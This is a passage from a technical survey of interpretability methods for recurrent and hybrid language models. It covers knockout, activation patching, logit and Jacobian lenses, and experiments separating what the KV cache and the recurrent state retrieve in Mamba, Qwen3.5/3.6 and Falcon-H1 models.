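| Hidden tokens | Layers where hiding them hurt | Likely reason |
|---|---|---|
| Whole subject | Early layers | The model is combining the subject's tokens into one entity |
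| Last subject token | Around 20–21 | The model needs the full subject to retrieve facts about it |
| Whole subject | 43–48 | Information about the subject is moving to later tokens |
| Rest of the prompt | Early to middle layers, by up to 50% | Information about the relation is moving to later tokens |

The dip at layers 43–48 matches the switch at layer 46 well. The dip around layers 20–21 is more ambiguous, because replacing $x_k$ also changes what the block writes at token $k$. The edit may make the answer less likely by disrupting retrieval at the subject token, even if no later token needed to read from it at that depth. This would fit the path-blocking result, in which the subject token still depended on its own blocks until about layer 27.

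The edit hides a token from every later position, so it also can't show whether information about the subject reaches the last token directly or through the tokens in between.

It seems possible to avoid the original obstacle by running each layer's convolution and SSM twice, once normally and once with $x_k$ replaced by its average, and using the second result only at the last position. This would cut the connection from token $k$ to the last token exactly, including everything that passes through the convolution and SiLU. Neither Sen Sharma and colleagues nor the later study below reports trying it.

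### Knockout in Mamba-1 and Mamba-2

Endy and colleagues adapted attention knockout to Mamba by setting the hidden-attention weight between two positions to zero. They tested three sizes each of Mamba-1 and Mamba-2, along with Falcon-Mamba, a 7-billion-parameter model with the Mamba-1 design. For comparison, they applied ordinary knockout to GPT-2, Llama 3 and Mistral. In most experiments they cut every connection from a group of tokens to the last token in nine consecutive layers, then measured the relative change in the correct answer's probability. The main comparison used 672 facts that every model compared recalled correctly, so differences in knowledge should not affect the results much.

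| Source of the cut connections | Mamba models | Transformers |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | Clear drop in the late-middle layers | Same |
| Relation words | Matter mainly in later layers | Matter mainly in early layers in GPT-2 |
| First token of the prompt | Little effect | Strong effect in nearly all models |
| Last token itself | In Mamba-1 and Falcon-Mamba, a drop and then a sharp rise in later layers | Little effect |

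The result for the subject is the most consistent. It appears in every model and is centred at roughly 70% of the depth in the Mamba models, which agrees with the switch that Sen Sharma and colleagues found by patching. The result also held for several window sizes, although narrower windows had smaller effects. A nine-layer window covers 37.5% of the network in the smallest models, so depths are less precise there.

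The difference at the first token probably arises because attention weights have to sum to 1, while Mamba's weights do not. An attention head with nothing useful to read must still put its weight somewhere, and in many transformers that weight goes to the first token.

When Endy and colleagues cut the last token's connection to itself in the last nine layers of Mamba-1, the probability of the correct answer rose sharply to nearly 1, however low it had been. They used narrower windows of layers to trace the rise to the final layer alone, but did not explain it.

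The final layer may normally flatten the output distribution. Since the study included only facts for which the correct token already ranked first, anything that sharpened the distribution would push that token's probability towards 1, whether or not the final layer is involved in recalling facts. A logit lens could help to check this. If the readout just before the final layer ranks the same token first but gives it a much higher probability, flattening is the likely explanation. If the order of the top tokens changes, the final layer is doing something more specific.

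Endy and colleagues only partly overcome the earlier obstacle. Unlike Sen Sharma and colleagues, they can choose which token stops receiving information, and they show that a plain version of knockout has clear effects at consistent depths. But they remove only the connection inside the SSM and leave the convolution intact. If each of the last four words in their example prompt "Beats Music is owned by" is one token, the convolution at "by" covers "Music", "is", "owned" and "by", so "by" can still receive information from "Music" in every layer where the knockout is applied.

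A large drop still shows that the cut connection mattered, but a small drop is weak evidence that the model didn't need the information, which may have arrived by another route. The convolution might also account for some of the difference in relation words. In this prompt, after the connections from "Beats Music" are cut, the model can still read whatever the convolution has copied forward into "is" and "owned". Some of the apparent dependence on relation words in Mamba's later layers could therefore be dependence on the subject. Ensign and Garriga-Alonso's finding that a convolution shifts names forward by one position makes this plausible, but nobody appears to have tested it on these facts.

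### What a lens would probably show

A logit lens on the early site would probably not show "basketball" at "Jordan". This is an inference from the causal results and from work on transformers, since there appear to be no published logit-lens or tuned-lens readings of these facts in Mamba 2.8b.

The logit lens and the tuned lens both decode a state as a prediction of the next word. After "Michael Jordan", the next word in the prompt is "professionally", and in ordinary text it might be "was" or a comma. Suppose the state at "Jordan" gives a score of 3 to "was" and 1 to "basketball", so the top decoded word is "was". A later layer could still copy only the "basketball" component to the end of the prompt, where it would determine the answer. A component could also affect the answer without pointing in the output direction for "basketball", because later layers can convert it into that direction.

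Hernandez and colleagues found good evidence for this in GPT-J. Decoding the subject's state directly, as the logit lens does, recovered far fewer answers than their relation-specific maps. For the relation "plays the sport of", the maps worked well between layers 7 and 17 and then failed abruptly. When they removed the relation words, so that the sport came immediately after the name, the maps' faithfulness kept improving in later layers. They suggest that late in the network, the state at the subject token loses facts about the subject and is used to predict the next word instead.

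They also gave GPT-J 11,891 prompts that pushed it towards a false answer, for instance by stating twice that the capital of England is Oslo. The model's top answer was correct 2% of the time, while the attribute lens, applied at the last mention of the subject, ranked the true answer first 54% of the time. So a fact can be present at the subject token even when the model outputs a different answer.

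The J-lens should do better at the early site because it includes effects on later positions. But it averages over many contexts, so it should favour facts that come up whenever the subject does, such as Jordan's sport, over facts like his birthplace. The entity lens gives a rough idea of how uneven the J-lens's results might be, even though Rohweder and colleagues fitted the entity lens specifically for this kind of fact. On OLMo-3-7B, the correct answer was among the entity lens's top five words for 42% of capitals and 36% of athletes' sports, but only 2% of company headquarters. These figures include facts the model may not know, so they somewhat understate what the lens can find. All three relations were in the set Sen Sharma and colleagues used for patching.

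The causal results suggest where to look in Mamba 2.8b. At the subject's last token, the best layers are probably 28 to 46, after most of the enrichment and before the answer moves to later tokens. At the prompt's last token, evidence for "basketball" over "soccer" should appear mostly after layer 46.

### Lens readings of facts in Mamba

The most direct logit-lens readings of factual answers come from Shinde's compressed Mamba-2, all taken at the prompt's last token. Capital cities settled at ranks 3 to 5 and never reached first place. The only answer that ranked first was the one to "Two plus two equals", at layer 31. Shinde attributes the capitals' lower ranks to weak factual recall in a model of this size, and the uncompressed original didn't rank city names first either.

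The prompt may be part of the cause. At layer 33, the words the lens gave included "located", which is a good continuation of "The capital of France is". A rank of 3 for "Paris" may therefore understate how well the model recalls the fact, for the same reason that a lens at the subject token can miss the answer.

The study also suggests that an answer's rank may not show when the model recalls a fact. The rank of "Paris" improved rapidly from layer 15 to layer 31, but swapping hidden states between countries didn't reverse the answers until layers 32 to 36, so the early improvement may have little to do with France. If the hidden states at those earlier layers encode only that the question is about a capital, "Paris", "Berlin" and "Rome" could all rise together. Comparing the scores for "Paris" and "Berlin" across the France and Germany prompts would separate this general rise from recall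 of the particular fact.

Wang and Reid apply the J-lens to Mamba-2 2.7B and report a readout at the subject itself. The model correctly completes "The US state where the Space Needle is located shares its northern border with" with Canada. "Seattle" does not appear in the prompt, but lenses on both the residual stream and the recurrent state recover it at the end of "Needle". Over the tokens of "its northern border", "Seattle" falls outside the residual lens's top 100 at every layer they read. It ranks first again at the last token, in a later layer. In the recurrent state of block 28, it ranks first at every token from "Needle" to the end of the prompt.

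One would expect this if Mamba retrieves facts at the subject token and carries them forward in its recurrent state. But it is a selected example, and it doesn't show that the model used "Seattle" to reach "Canada". The question is about a state, so the step it requires is Washington, and "Seattle" may appear only because it is strongly associated with the Space Needle.

By contrast, in their example about the month whose birthstone is the emerald, "May" becomes prominent in the residual stream only near the end of the prompt and never enters the state lens's top 100, yet the model correctly answers 5. The model may have retrieved the month late, or the state may have carried it in a form that the lens can't read.

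A more systematic test could use the 400 prompt pairs that Sen Sharma and colleagues used for patching. One could apply the logit lens, the J-lens and the relation-specific maps at both sites, then compare the score difference between the two competing answers at every layer with the patching effects. A lens that showed no sign of "basketball" at "Jordan" between layers 28 and 46, where patching has a strong effect, would be missing information that the model uses.

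## Lenses on models that mix attention and recurrent layers

The purely recurrent models discussed so far have at most 7 billion parameters. Recurrent layers also appear in much larger models, usually in hybrids with full-attention layers.

### How hybrids combine the two kinds of layer

The Qwen3.5 and Qwen3.6 models repeat a group of three recurrent Gated DeltaNet layers followed by one full-attention layer. Qwen3.5-9B has eight such groups, according to *dQwen3.5* (2026), and Qwen3.6-27B has 16. The ratio of recurrent to attention layers varies between hybrids, and Raschka, in *hybrid attention*, considers it more informative than the label "hybrid". For Qwen3.5, *What Broke & Why* (2026) reports that a ratio of three to one gave the best validation perplexity, while seven to one weakened recall. Removing the Gated DeltaNet layers raised perplexity more than 35,000-fold, while removing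 the attention layers raised it about 82-fold. The comparison is uneven because there are three times as many Gated DeltaNet layers, but a study of only the attention layers would clearly miss a lot.

Each Qwen layer writes to the residual stream twice:

$$a=h_\ell+\text{Mix}(\text{norm}(h_\ell)),\qquad h_{\ell+1}=a+\text{FFN}(\text{norm}(a))$$

Mix is Gated DeltaNet in three of every four layers and attention in the fourth, and FFN is the feed-forward network. A Qwen layer is easier to separate into components than a Mamba block because Mix and FFN write to the residual stream separately.

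Falcon-H1, a family of "hybrid-head" models from 2025, has a parallel layout instead. Each block runs attention heads and Mamba-2 heads on the same input and adds both results to the stream:

$$a=h_\ell+W_A\,o^{\text{attention}}+W_R\,o^{\text{SSM}}$$

When a block runs attention and SSM heads in parallel, a lens on the residual stream shows only the sum of their outputs. If the attention heads raise the score for Paris by 2 and the SSM heads lower it by 1.5, the score rises by only 0.5, and the block appears to have had little effect. Decoding the two outputs separately would reveal the opposing effects, provided that each output is meaningful on its own (Assumption 5). In an interleaved model, reading the stream before and after a layer is enough to see what that layer added.

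### The Gated DeltaNet update

Each head of a Gated DeltaNet layer keeps a matrix $S_t$ as its recurrent state. At every token the layer computes a query $q_t$, a key $k_t$ of length 1, a value $v_t$, and a decay $\alpha_t$ and write strength $\beta_t$ that both normally lie between 0 and 1.

$$S_t=\alpha_tS_{t-1}+\beta_t\big(v_t-\alpha_tS_{t-1}k_t\big)k_t^\top,\qquad o_t=S_tq_t$$

The term $\alpha_tS_{t-1}k_t$ is the value the decayed state returns for the current key. The layer writes only the difference between the new value and the returned one, which *What Broke & Why* calls the prediction error. Suppose there is no decay, the state returns 3 for some key, and the same key now arrives with the value 5. Plain linear attention would add the two and return 8. Gated DeltaNet would return 5 if $\beta_t$ is 1, and 4 if it is 0.5. *On the Design of Qwen3.8-Next Architecture* (2026), which keeps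 the three-to-one layout, calls this update a targeted erase-and-write.

How precisely a write erases old values depends on how distinct the keys are. If an old key and a new one have a cosine similarity of 0.5, a full-strength write under the new key removes a quarter of what the old key would have returned and adds half of the new value to the result.

According to *Beyond K/V Caches* (2026), a short convolution mixes neighbouring tokens before the layer forms queries, keys and values, much as in Mamba. After the query reads the updated matrix, the layer normalises the result, applies an output gate and projects it into the residual stream.

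Like Mamba's update, this one can be unrolled into a sum over earlier positions:

$$o_t=\sum_{j\le t}w_{t,j}\,v_j,\qquad w_{t,j}=\beta_j\,k_j^\top M_{j+1}\cdots M_t\,q_t,\qquad M_i=\alpha_i\big(I-\beta_ik_ik_i^\top\big)$$

The matrices $M_i$ carry the erasing as well as the decay.

### What each kind of layer offers a researcher

Attention and recurrent layers write vectors of the same size to the same residual stream, so one lens can read the stream after either. The input-token echo should again depend on whether the model ties its embeddings. *dQwen3.5* reports that the Qwen3.5 models up to 4 billion parameters tie their embeddings and the 9-billion-parameter model does not. If tying causes the echo, the logit lens should repeat the input in the early layers of the 4B model but not in those of the 9B model. This would be easy to test because both models have 32 layers, though the 9B model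 is about twice the size of the 4B model.

The layers differ in what else a researcher can inspect. A full-attention layer computes a weight for every pair of positions, and these weights show where its content came from. A Gated DeltaNet layer doesn't compute the weights $w_{t,j}$ when it generates text. Recovering them takes extra work, and they call for the same caution in interpretation as Mamba's hidden attention. This difference limited the method in *TokenGate* (2026), which drops unimportant tokens by adjusting attention weights. In Qwen3.5, the method could adjust only the full-attention layers, and the Gated DeltaNet layers built their states from the remaining tokens.

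Mazaheri also reports that Gated DeltaNet layers can't be split into heads, but that seems too strong. In Qwen3.6-27B each of these layers has 48 value heads, and because the output projection is linear, one can in principle compute and decode each head's share of the layer's output. The usual next step, looking up which tokens a head attended to, isn't available.

### What the Jacobian lens includes

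In the standard description of the J-lens, as in *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, a small nudge reaches later positions through attention. In a hybrid model, the nudge also reaches them through recurrent states and convolutions.

The simplest case has one layer above the vector that the lens reads. Hold that layer's queries, keys, gates and normalisers fixed, and ignore its convolution and feed-forward network. If $W_v$ produces the values and $W_o$ is the output projection, with any fixed gating included in it, then for each head

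$$\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}=\delta_{t',t}\,I+c_{t',t}\,W_oW_v$$

where $\delta_{t',t}$ is 1 if the two positions are the same and 0 otherwise. In a full-attention layer, $c_{t',t}$ is the attention weight, and the nudge travels through the KV cache. In a Gated DeltaNet layer it is $w_{t',t}$, and the nudge travels through the recurrent state. The logit lens keeps only the identity matrix $I$, so it leaves out both routes. The J-lens averages everything.

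With more layers, a nudge can travel through a combination of recurrent states and KV caches. Qwen3.6-27B has 18 Gated DeltaNet layers and six full-attention layers above layer 39. A nudge can pass to a later token through the recurrent state of layer 40, for example, and then to a still later token through the KV cache of layer 43.

Averaging over contexts may preserve attention routes better than recurrent ones, because attention weights are never negative, whereas recurrent weights can change sign between contexts and cancel out. The length of the fitting passages also matters, because 128 tokens are too few to show how a recurrent state or a cache carries information over thousands. Nobody appears to have measured either effect in a hybrid model.

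It is also unclear how much the later positions contribute overall. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* got the same qualitative results when it counted only effects at the same position or held attention patterns fixed. *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts* found that the Jacobians in the dense Qwen3-8B were concentrated at the same position and at a few source and target positions.

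Edits give a clearer sign that the J-lens captures information that later tokens use. *MicroLens* edited the activations of the dense Gemma-3-4B-it as it answered questions about capitals. Swapping one country for another at the country's token, using J-lens directions at layer 20, produced the new country's capital in 73% of cases, compared with 2% for logit-lens directions. When the edit pushed the last token directly towards a chosen capital, the logit-lens direction worked from layer 7, but the J-lens direction worked only from layer 28. Part of the difference must come from the J-lens's correction for drift. A similar test on a hybrid would show whether J-lens directions work as well when information about the country reaches later tokens partly through a recurrent state.

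### Finding a hidden language in Qwen3.6-27B

The most detailed lens study of a hybrid is Mazaheri's, from August 2026. It examines Gurnee and colleagues' observation that a concept is more visible through the J-lens when the task requires the model to use it flexibly. One explanation is that the concept is always present at the position where the model answers, and the task determines whether it becomes readable. Another is that the model brings it there only when needed.

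Mazaheri's main test model was Qwen3.6-27B, with a published J-lens covering 63 of its 64 layers. That lens has no record of how well its fitting converged, so Mazaheri fitted new lenses for three of the other test models.

Each prompt has a table that assigns letters to four languages, then a passage in one of them, then an instruction. The model never sees a statement of which language the passage is in. For a Japanese passage, with K for Japanese and V for Swedish, the five versions are:

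| Version | Instruction | Correct answer | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic | Continue the passage | The next sentence | 61.5% |
| Report | Name the passage's language | Japanese | 98% |
| Flexible | Give the letter for the passage's language | K | 94% |
| Control | Say whether the passage contains a question mark | Yes or no | 94% |
| Supplied | Treat the language as Swedish and give its letter | V | 100% |

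All five versions use the same letter table. When Mazaheri deliberately included the language's name in only some of them, the main effect grew by 26%, so even a small mismatch between prompts can produce a convincing false result.

Visibility here is the share of the vocabulary that the correct language outranks in the J-lens readout, averaged over layers 24 to 59. It was 0.089 higher in the flexible version than in the control (95% interval 0.080 to 0.098), although accuracy was the same. It was 0.050 higher than in the supplied version, which also uses the letter table but doesn't require identifying the language. The difference between the flexible and supplied versions was also positive in phi-4, Llama-3.1-8B and gemma-4-31B, so it doesn't depend on recurrent layers.

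A linear classifier could identify the language in every version. Its accuracy ranged from 57.5% in the control to 80.8% in the report version, compared with 9% when the labels were scrambled. The language is therefore present to some degree even when the model doesn't need it and the lens barely shows it.

### Where the language arrives

To find where the readable form comes from, Mazaheri used activation patching, replacing one component's output near the end of the prompt with its value from a "donor" prompt in another language. Mazaheri then used the J-lens to measure how far the donor's language had risen in the ranking three to five layers later. In this table, a rise of 1 means that about a tenth as many words ranked above it. The "Mix" column covers attention or Gated DeltaNet, depending on the layer.

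| Layer | Kind of layer | Whole stream | Mix output | Feed-forward output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | Full attention | 0.023 | 0.001 | 0.006 |
| 27 | Full attention | 0.001 | 0.007 | −0.005 |
| 33 | Gated DeltaNet | −0.021 | 0.010 | −0.009 |
| 36 | Gated DeltaNet | 0.437 | 0.104 | −0.044 |
| 39 | Full attention | 1.908 | 1.618 | −0.400 |
| 42 | Gated DeltaNet | 1.596 | −0.011 | −0.086 |
| 45 | Gated DeltaNet | 1.062 | 0.006 | 0.000 |
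| 48 | Gated DeltaNet | 0.908 | 0.064 | −0.004 |

Patching the stream at layer 39 moved the donor's language about 80-fold up the ranking. Across four ways of pairing the prompts, this effect was 25 to 38 times the largest effect at any tested layer below 36, with a lowest confidence limit of 17 times. Attention at layer 39 alone produced most of the rise. In the control version, the same attention output had an effect of only 0.098, so the model moves far more of this information when the question requires it.

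This is good evidence that the model brings the language to the answer position, but weaker evidence about which kind of layer does so. Mazaheri tested every third layer, and every fourth layer uses full attention, so layer 39 is the only full-attention layer in the table between 36 and 48. Layers 35, 43 and 47 were not tested. The stream already shows an effect of 0.437 at layer 36, and that layer's mixing step accounts for little of it, so layer 35 is an obvious candidate for some of the rest. The absence of an effect at layers 15 and 27 shows that full attention does not produce the effect at every depth.

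Mazaheri's second task is to track objects as they are swapped. The Gated DeltaNet output at layer 48 raised the right concept's percentile rank by 0.009 to 0.023, depending on the pairing, compared with 0.016 to 0.030 for attention at layer 39. Mazaheri concludes that both layers contribute to this task, whereas layer 39 dominates on languages.

However, the comparison uses two different measures. The tracking effects are in percentile rank, and by that measure layer 48 also matches layer 39 on the language task, at 0.0141 against 0.0135. The 25-fold difference between them appears only on the logarithmic measure. So a recurrent layer appears to contribute on both tasks, but it isn't clear that its share depends on the task. Layer 48's input also includes layer 39's output, so layer 48 may partly repeat information that attention added earlier.

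### When the patch changes the answer

The same kind of patch can test behaviour without a lens. Suppose the target passage is Japanese and the donor's is Turkish, and each prompt has a table that assigns random letters to languages. If the patch carries over only the language, the model should answer with the letter the target's table gives for Turkish. From the rate of that answer, Mazaheri subtracted how often the model gave the other wrong letters, because a patch that just breaks the computation would produce all of them.

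Patches up to layer 33 had no detectable effect. At layer 36 the predicted letter appeared 7 to 11 percentage points more often than the other wrong letters, and at layers 39 and 42 the difference was 30 to 40 points. From layer 48 on, the model gave the target's correct answer only about a fifth of the time, which suggests that the patch was replacing the whole computation. The result can be interpreted only at layers 36 to 42, which lie 56% to 66% of the way through the network.

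In gemma-4-31B, which is dense, only layer 37 of 62, 60% of the way through, gave a clear result in all three pairings. Three layers later, the donor's letter appeared far more often, but accuracy had fallen to between 9% and 15%. The agreement suggests that depth matters more than where the recurrent layers are placed, but the evidence comes from two models and, in gemma-4, a single layer. Results from Llama-3.1-8B couldn't settle the question, because the model solved only 61% of the flexible prompts before any patching.

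The window may start where it does because later layers undo earlier patches. A language patched in at layer 33 had disappeared from the readout by layers 46 to 51, while about half of the effect survived when the patch was made at layer 36, and nearly all of it at layer 39. Mazaheri suspects that later layers reread the passage and restore the original language. In a hybrid model, they could reread it from the KV cache or the recurrent states, since the patch changes neither store's record of the passage. The next section describes experiments that can separate these routes by filling the two stores from different prompts.

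### Readout size and causal effect

A large change in a lens readout doesn't imply a large change in behaviour. On 80 pairs of language prompts, Mazaheri compared patches of the whole stream at layer 39, that layer's attention output, and a single attention head. All three raised the donor's language in the lens readout by between 1.63 and 1.83 on the logarithmic scale. But their effects on the score difference between the predicted letter and the other wrong letters differed 7.4-fold. The stream patch newly produced the predicted answer in 29 cases, the attention patch in one, and the single-head patch in none.

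The direction the lens reads still plays some part. Removing the donor language's J-lens direction from the layer-39 patch lowered the rate of the predicted answer by 11 to 19 percentage points, while removing an equally large random component had almost no effect. But at least half of the patch's effect remained without the J-lens direction, so the stream must carry something else that helps select the letter.

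Adding up the visible contributions doesn't recover the missing part either. Mazaheri patched the mixing and feed-forward outputs of all seven layers from 36 to 42 at once, which raised the predicted answer's advantage by only 2.5 points. Patching the stream after layer 42 raised it by 42.5. The patched outputs came from both attention and recurrent layers, so the failure can't be due to leaving out the recurrent layers. The patched outputs may have been inconsistent with the unpatched stream they were added to.

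NVIDIA's hybrid Nemotron 3.5 shows the opposite mismatch. Wang and Reid found that its J-lens beat the logit lens on only one of the six sets of intermediate-concept prompts, fewer than in Mamba-2 or Pythia. Yet edits along those J-lens directions put the chosen substitute among the top five outputs in 605 of 621 trials. The original form of the swap also redirected 31 of 90 two-step questions to the requested answer, more than in any other model the study edited this way. Nemotron may have led because it is much larger than the others and answered more of the questions correctly before the edits.

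Results for the recurrent state were similarly uneven. When Wang and Reid inserted a word's direction into Nemotron's recurrent states, the model named the word in 93 of 99 trials, but it never did so when they inserted the direction into the residual stream. The inserted vectors were eight times the normal activation size, and the reply was prefilled with a statement that the model had detected a thought, so this isn't evidence that the model notices its own states unprompted. State edits meant to redirect two-step questions succeeded in at most five of 90 trials.

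### Which warnings are specific to hybrids

Dense transformers also show a gap between what a lens can read and what the model uses. In two-step questions such as the capital of the state containing Dallas, *MicroLens* could read the state at both the city's token and the answer position. Swapping the state at the city's token could change the answer in 92% to 98% of cases, but the model did not use the state at the answer position. *Interpreting Language Model Hidden States at Scale* likewise found that the components where a behaviour is most visible need not be the best places to intervene.

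Percentile rank is misleading in any model with a large vocabulary. Qwen3.6-27B has a vocabulary of 248,320 tokens, so moving from rank 25 to rank 1 changes the percentile by only 0.0001. In one control prompt, the correct language had a percentile of 0.9953 but ranked only 1,155th, and the top words were about sentences. The flexible and control versions differed most at layer 26 when measured by percentile, but at layer 41 on the logarithmic scale.

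The lens can score only single tokens, so the tokeniser limits which answers it can test. In Qwen3.6-27B, a space followed by any digit, such as " 7", takes two tokens, so Mazaheri's tests could not use a task with a numerical answer.

The choice of donor prompts also affects the results in any architecture. On the tracking task, 15 to 23 of 42 components had significant effects, depending on how Mazaheri paired the prompts, but only 14 did under all four pairings. Most of the unstable results came from individual attention heads.

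The hybrid design creates three problems. First, a component labelled "attention" may be recurrent, as it is at layers 36, 42, 45 and 48 in Mazaheri's test. Second, measurements that need attention weights cover only a quarter of the layers. Third, sampling layers at regular intervals can distort the results, because a step of three reaches a full-attention layer only once every 12 layers, and a step of four reaches only one kind of layer. Testing every layer near an apparent peak avoids this third problem.

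### Hybrids in other Jacobian-lens studies

Several J-lens studies from 2026 used hybrids, sometimes without identifying them as such:

| Work | Hybrid models | Other models |
|---|---|---|
| Mazaheri | Qwen3.6-27B, Qwen3.5-9B | phi-4, Llama-3.1-8B, gemma-4-31B |
| Wang and Reid, on Mamba | Nemotron 3.5, and earlier results for Qwen3.6-27B | Mamba-1, Mamba-2, Mamba-3, Pythia |
| *J-lens / R-lens / Template-lens artifacts* | Qwen3.6-27B, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | DeepSeek-V4-Flash |
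| *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts* | None | Qwen3-8B |
| *MicroLens* | None | Gemma-3-4B-it |

Gong and colleagues' main test models were dense too, and Anthropic has not published the architecture of the Claude models in the original study.

The earlier Qwen3.6-27B results come from *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens* (Wang and Reid, 2026), which studies models that run the same layers several times and uses Qwen3.6-27B as its "standard" transformer for comparison. The later Mamba study also lists Qwen3.6-27B as a transformer and treats the residual stream as the only place a lens can read. This is a mistake, since 48 of the model's 64 layers keep a recurrent state.

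The mistake particularly affects the comparison between Qwen and Mamba-2. After a list of 80 words, the J-lens found an average of 0.7 earlier words in Qwen's stream, while the state lens found 6.7 in Mamba-2's recurrent states. Because nobody read Qwen's states, these figures can't show that Qwen keeps fewer words in a readable form. Wang and Reid did read Nemotron's states and found 3.1 words there, compared with 5.9 in Mamba-3, which has the same number of readable state blocks. Nemotron may store more of the list in its KV cache, but the two models differ in too many other ways for us to be sure.

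In the looped-model study, the J-lens mapped the states of Qwen, a hybrid model, forward across 39 layers. The top word decoded from the mapped states matched the model's final output only 2% of the time. But in a question about the currency of the country shaped like a boot, "Italy" could still be read from the mapped states. A lens can therefore preserve a particular concept across many layers, most of them recurrent, even when it predicts the output badly.

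No published work appears to compare lens quality after recurrent layers with lens quality after attention layers. Wang and Reid's scores use the best rank at any block, so they don't show where it occurred. The existing Qwen3.6-27B lens would allow the comparison, but averaging scores after each kind of layer would be misleading, because a word that is readable after layer 40 may have entered the stream at layer 39. A better test would measure how much each layer changes the rank of a known concept, then compare every full-attention layer with the recurrent layers just before and after it. Decoding the mixing and feed-forward writes separately would help show which of them changed the rank.

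## What attention and recurrent layers each retrieve in hybrid models

In a hybrid model, Anna's locker code could reach the end of the prompt through the KV cache or through the recurrent states. Either way, a lens on the residual stream should show the code by the last layers. But the route affects the layer after which the code should first appear, and whether a lens on the recurrent state could find it earlier.

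### Switching attention off

In *Hybrid Architectures for Language Models*, Bae, Acun and colleagues (2026) trained hybrids, pure transformers and pure Mamba models of up to 3 billion parameters under matched conditions, and the hybrids were best at retrieving from long contexts. *Attention Amnesia in Hybrid LLMs* (2026) attributes a disproportionate share of hybrids' long-range recall to a set of attention layers.

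*Some Attention is All You Need for Retrieval* (Michalak and Abreu, 2025) presents the strongest version of this view. Michalak and Abreu hid a sentence in up to 4,096 tokens of essays and asked RecurrentGemma-2B, RecurrentGemma-9B and Jamba-Mini-1.6 to find it. When they switched off every attention head, accuracy was zero in all three hybrids, and giving the model the text and question twice did not help. In Jamba, keeping five of the 32 heads in each attention layer was enough for near-perfect retrieval.

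They conclude that retrieval depends only on the attention layers. The experiment shows that attention is necessary, at least for the one hidden sentence they used in every prompt. It can't show that the SSM layers contribute nothing, because they never removed those layers. If retrieval takes two steps, one in each kind of layer, removing either kind would stop it.

### Keeping one store and emptying the other

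Afendulev, Dontsov and colleagues (2026), in *What Attention Recalls and Recurrence Controls in Hybrid Language Models*, leave all the layers in place and change only what those layers have stored. Their first method, split-prefill, runs the model over a context and saves the KV cache and the recurrent states, which include the convolutions' short memories. The model then processes a question through all its layers as usual, with one store restored and the other empty.

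The researchers gave the model four tasks: looking up a value in a dictionary of 15 to 30 entries, giving the item at a certain position in a short list, obeying an instruction such as "Answer only in French" when the question was in English, and keeping up a persona such as a pirate.

| Task | Qwen3.5-4B, both stores | KV cache only | State only | Falcon-H1-3B, both stores | KV cache only | State only |
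|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dictionary | 100% | 89% | 0% | 100% | 64% | 0% |
| List position | 100% | 98% | 0% | 96% | 83% | 0% |
| Language | 97% | 1% | 70% | 94% | 1% | 79% |
| Persona | 69% | 14% | 49% | 71% | 6% | 28% |

Exact retrieval keeps 64% to 98% of its full accuracy through the KV cache and none through the recurrent state. Some lists had only four items, so the recurrent state probably did not fail for lack of space.

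The retrieval result held in all nine hybrids tested. The highest state-only score was 2%, which Falcon-H1-34B reached on lists. The results for language and persona were less uniform. Falcon-H1-34B followed the language instruction 41% of the time with only the state and 25% with only the KV cache. The two larger Falcon models kept the persona better with the KV cache than with the state.

A software problem can produce a false zero here. Many public implementations use a restored recurrent state only when they process one token at a time. If they receive the whole question at once, they start from an empty state without raising an error, so the "state only" test runs with no context. Afendulev and colleagues therefore checked that restoring the state changed the output scores. For one model, the largest change was 0.0000 until they fed in the question token by token, and then it was 12.1.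 Anyone who patches or edits a hybrid's recurrent states should run the same check. The language scores in the table are further evidence that the state reached the model.

Another weakness, the researchers note, is that the two stores normally develop together, so pairing a full one with an empty one is partly outside the model's training distribution. That mismatch could cause some of the collapse.

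### Combining stores from two contexts

Their second method, state-swap, largely avoids this problem because the KV cache and the recurrent state both come from complete contexts. Each context has its own dictionary and language instruction, and the same key has a different value in each. The researchers combine the KV cache from one context with the recurrent state from the other, then ask the model for the value of a key.

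In Qwen3.5-4B, Qwen3.5-9B and Falcon-H1-3B, at least 99% of answers gave the value from the first context in the language of the second. The value almost always followed the KV cache in all nine models. The language followed the recurrent state less often in the larger Falcon models, in 87% to 89% of cases at 7 billion parameters and 71% to 72% at 34 billion.

The KV cache can still carry the language instruction. When asked which language it should answer in, Qwen3.5-9B with only the KV cache restored gave the correct English name, such as "French", 90% of the time, but it hardly ever answered in that language. With only the recurrent state restored, 95% of its answers named the language in the language itself, as in "Français". Falcon-H1-3B, by contrast, named the language in either form at most 10% of the time with only the recurrent state.

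For this reason Afendulev and colleagues make claims only about what each store makes the model do, not about everything it contains. Lens results suggest that this distinction matters. Wang and Reid could read a few words of an 80-word list from Nemotron 3.5's recurrent states, and adding the state's readout to the stream's improved the recovery of intermediate concepts on four of their six sets of prompts. A hybrid's state may well hold words that the model can't retrieve from it on request, although nobody has run both tests on the same model.

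### Recognising words that were never there

Afendulev and colleagues borrowed a test from psychology to see what the state preserves of a list. The model reads words such as "bed", "rest", "pillow" and "dream", and then has to say whether "sleep" was among them. It wasn't. With only the recurrent state, the models answered "yes" this often:

| Word in the question | Qwen3.5-4B | Qwen3.5-9B | Falcon-H1-3B | Falcon-H1-7B |
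|---|---|---|---|---|
| In the list | 98% | 93% | 72% | 99% |
| Absent but associated | 87% | 89% | 45% | 99% |
| Absent and unrelated | 10% | 1% | 0% | 18% |

With only the KV cache, the first three models wrongly accepted the associated word at most 5% of the time. The recurrent state seems to preserve the list's subject much better than its exact words. But Qwen3.5-27B wrongly accepted the associated word 29% of the time with either the cache or the state alone, so the contrast may not hold in larger models.

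A second test used compound words, with "sunflower" and "moonlight" in the list and a question about "sunlight". With only the state, Qwen3.5-4B output "yes" 32% of the time, compared with 18% or 5% when the list contained only one of the two parts. Afendulev and colleagues take this to mean that the state keeps the parts of words but not which parts belonged together. The evidence for that is thin, because in Qwen3.5-27B one part produced as many false answers as both, and Falcon-H1-7B output "yes" for 68% of unrelated words.

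Given the result of the first test, seeing "sleep" in a state lens after such a list is weak evidence that the prompt contained the word.

### Recurrent layers build the query

In split-prefill, the recurrent layers still process the question, even when the state from the context is gone. That could matter because attention can look up an entry only once the model has represented which entry it needs. *Who Asks, Who Answers* (Zeng, Feng and Chen, 2026) studies this step in Qwen3.5 and in Granite 4.0, which uses Mamba-2 and has attention in only four of its 40 layers.

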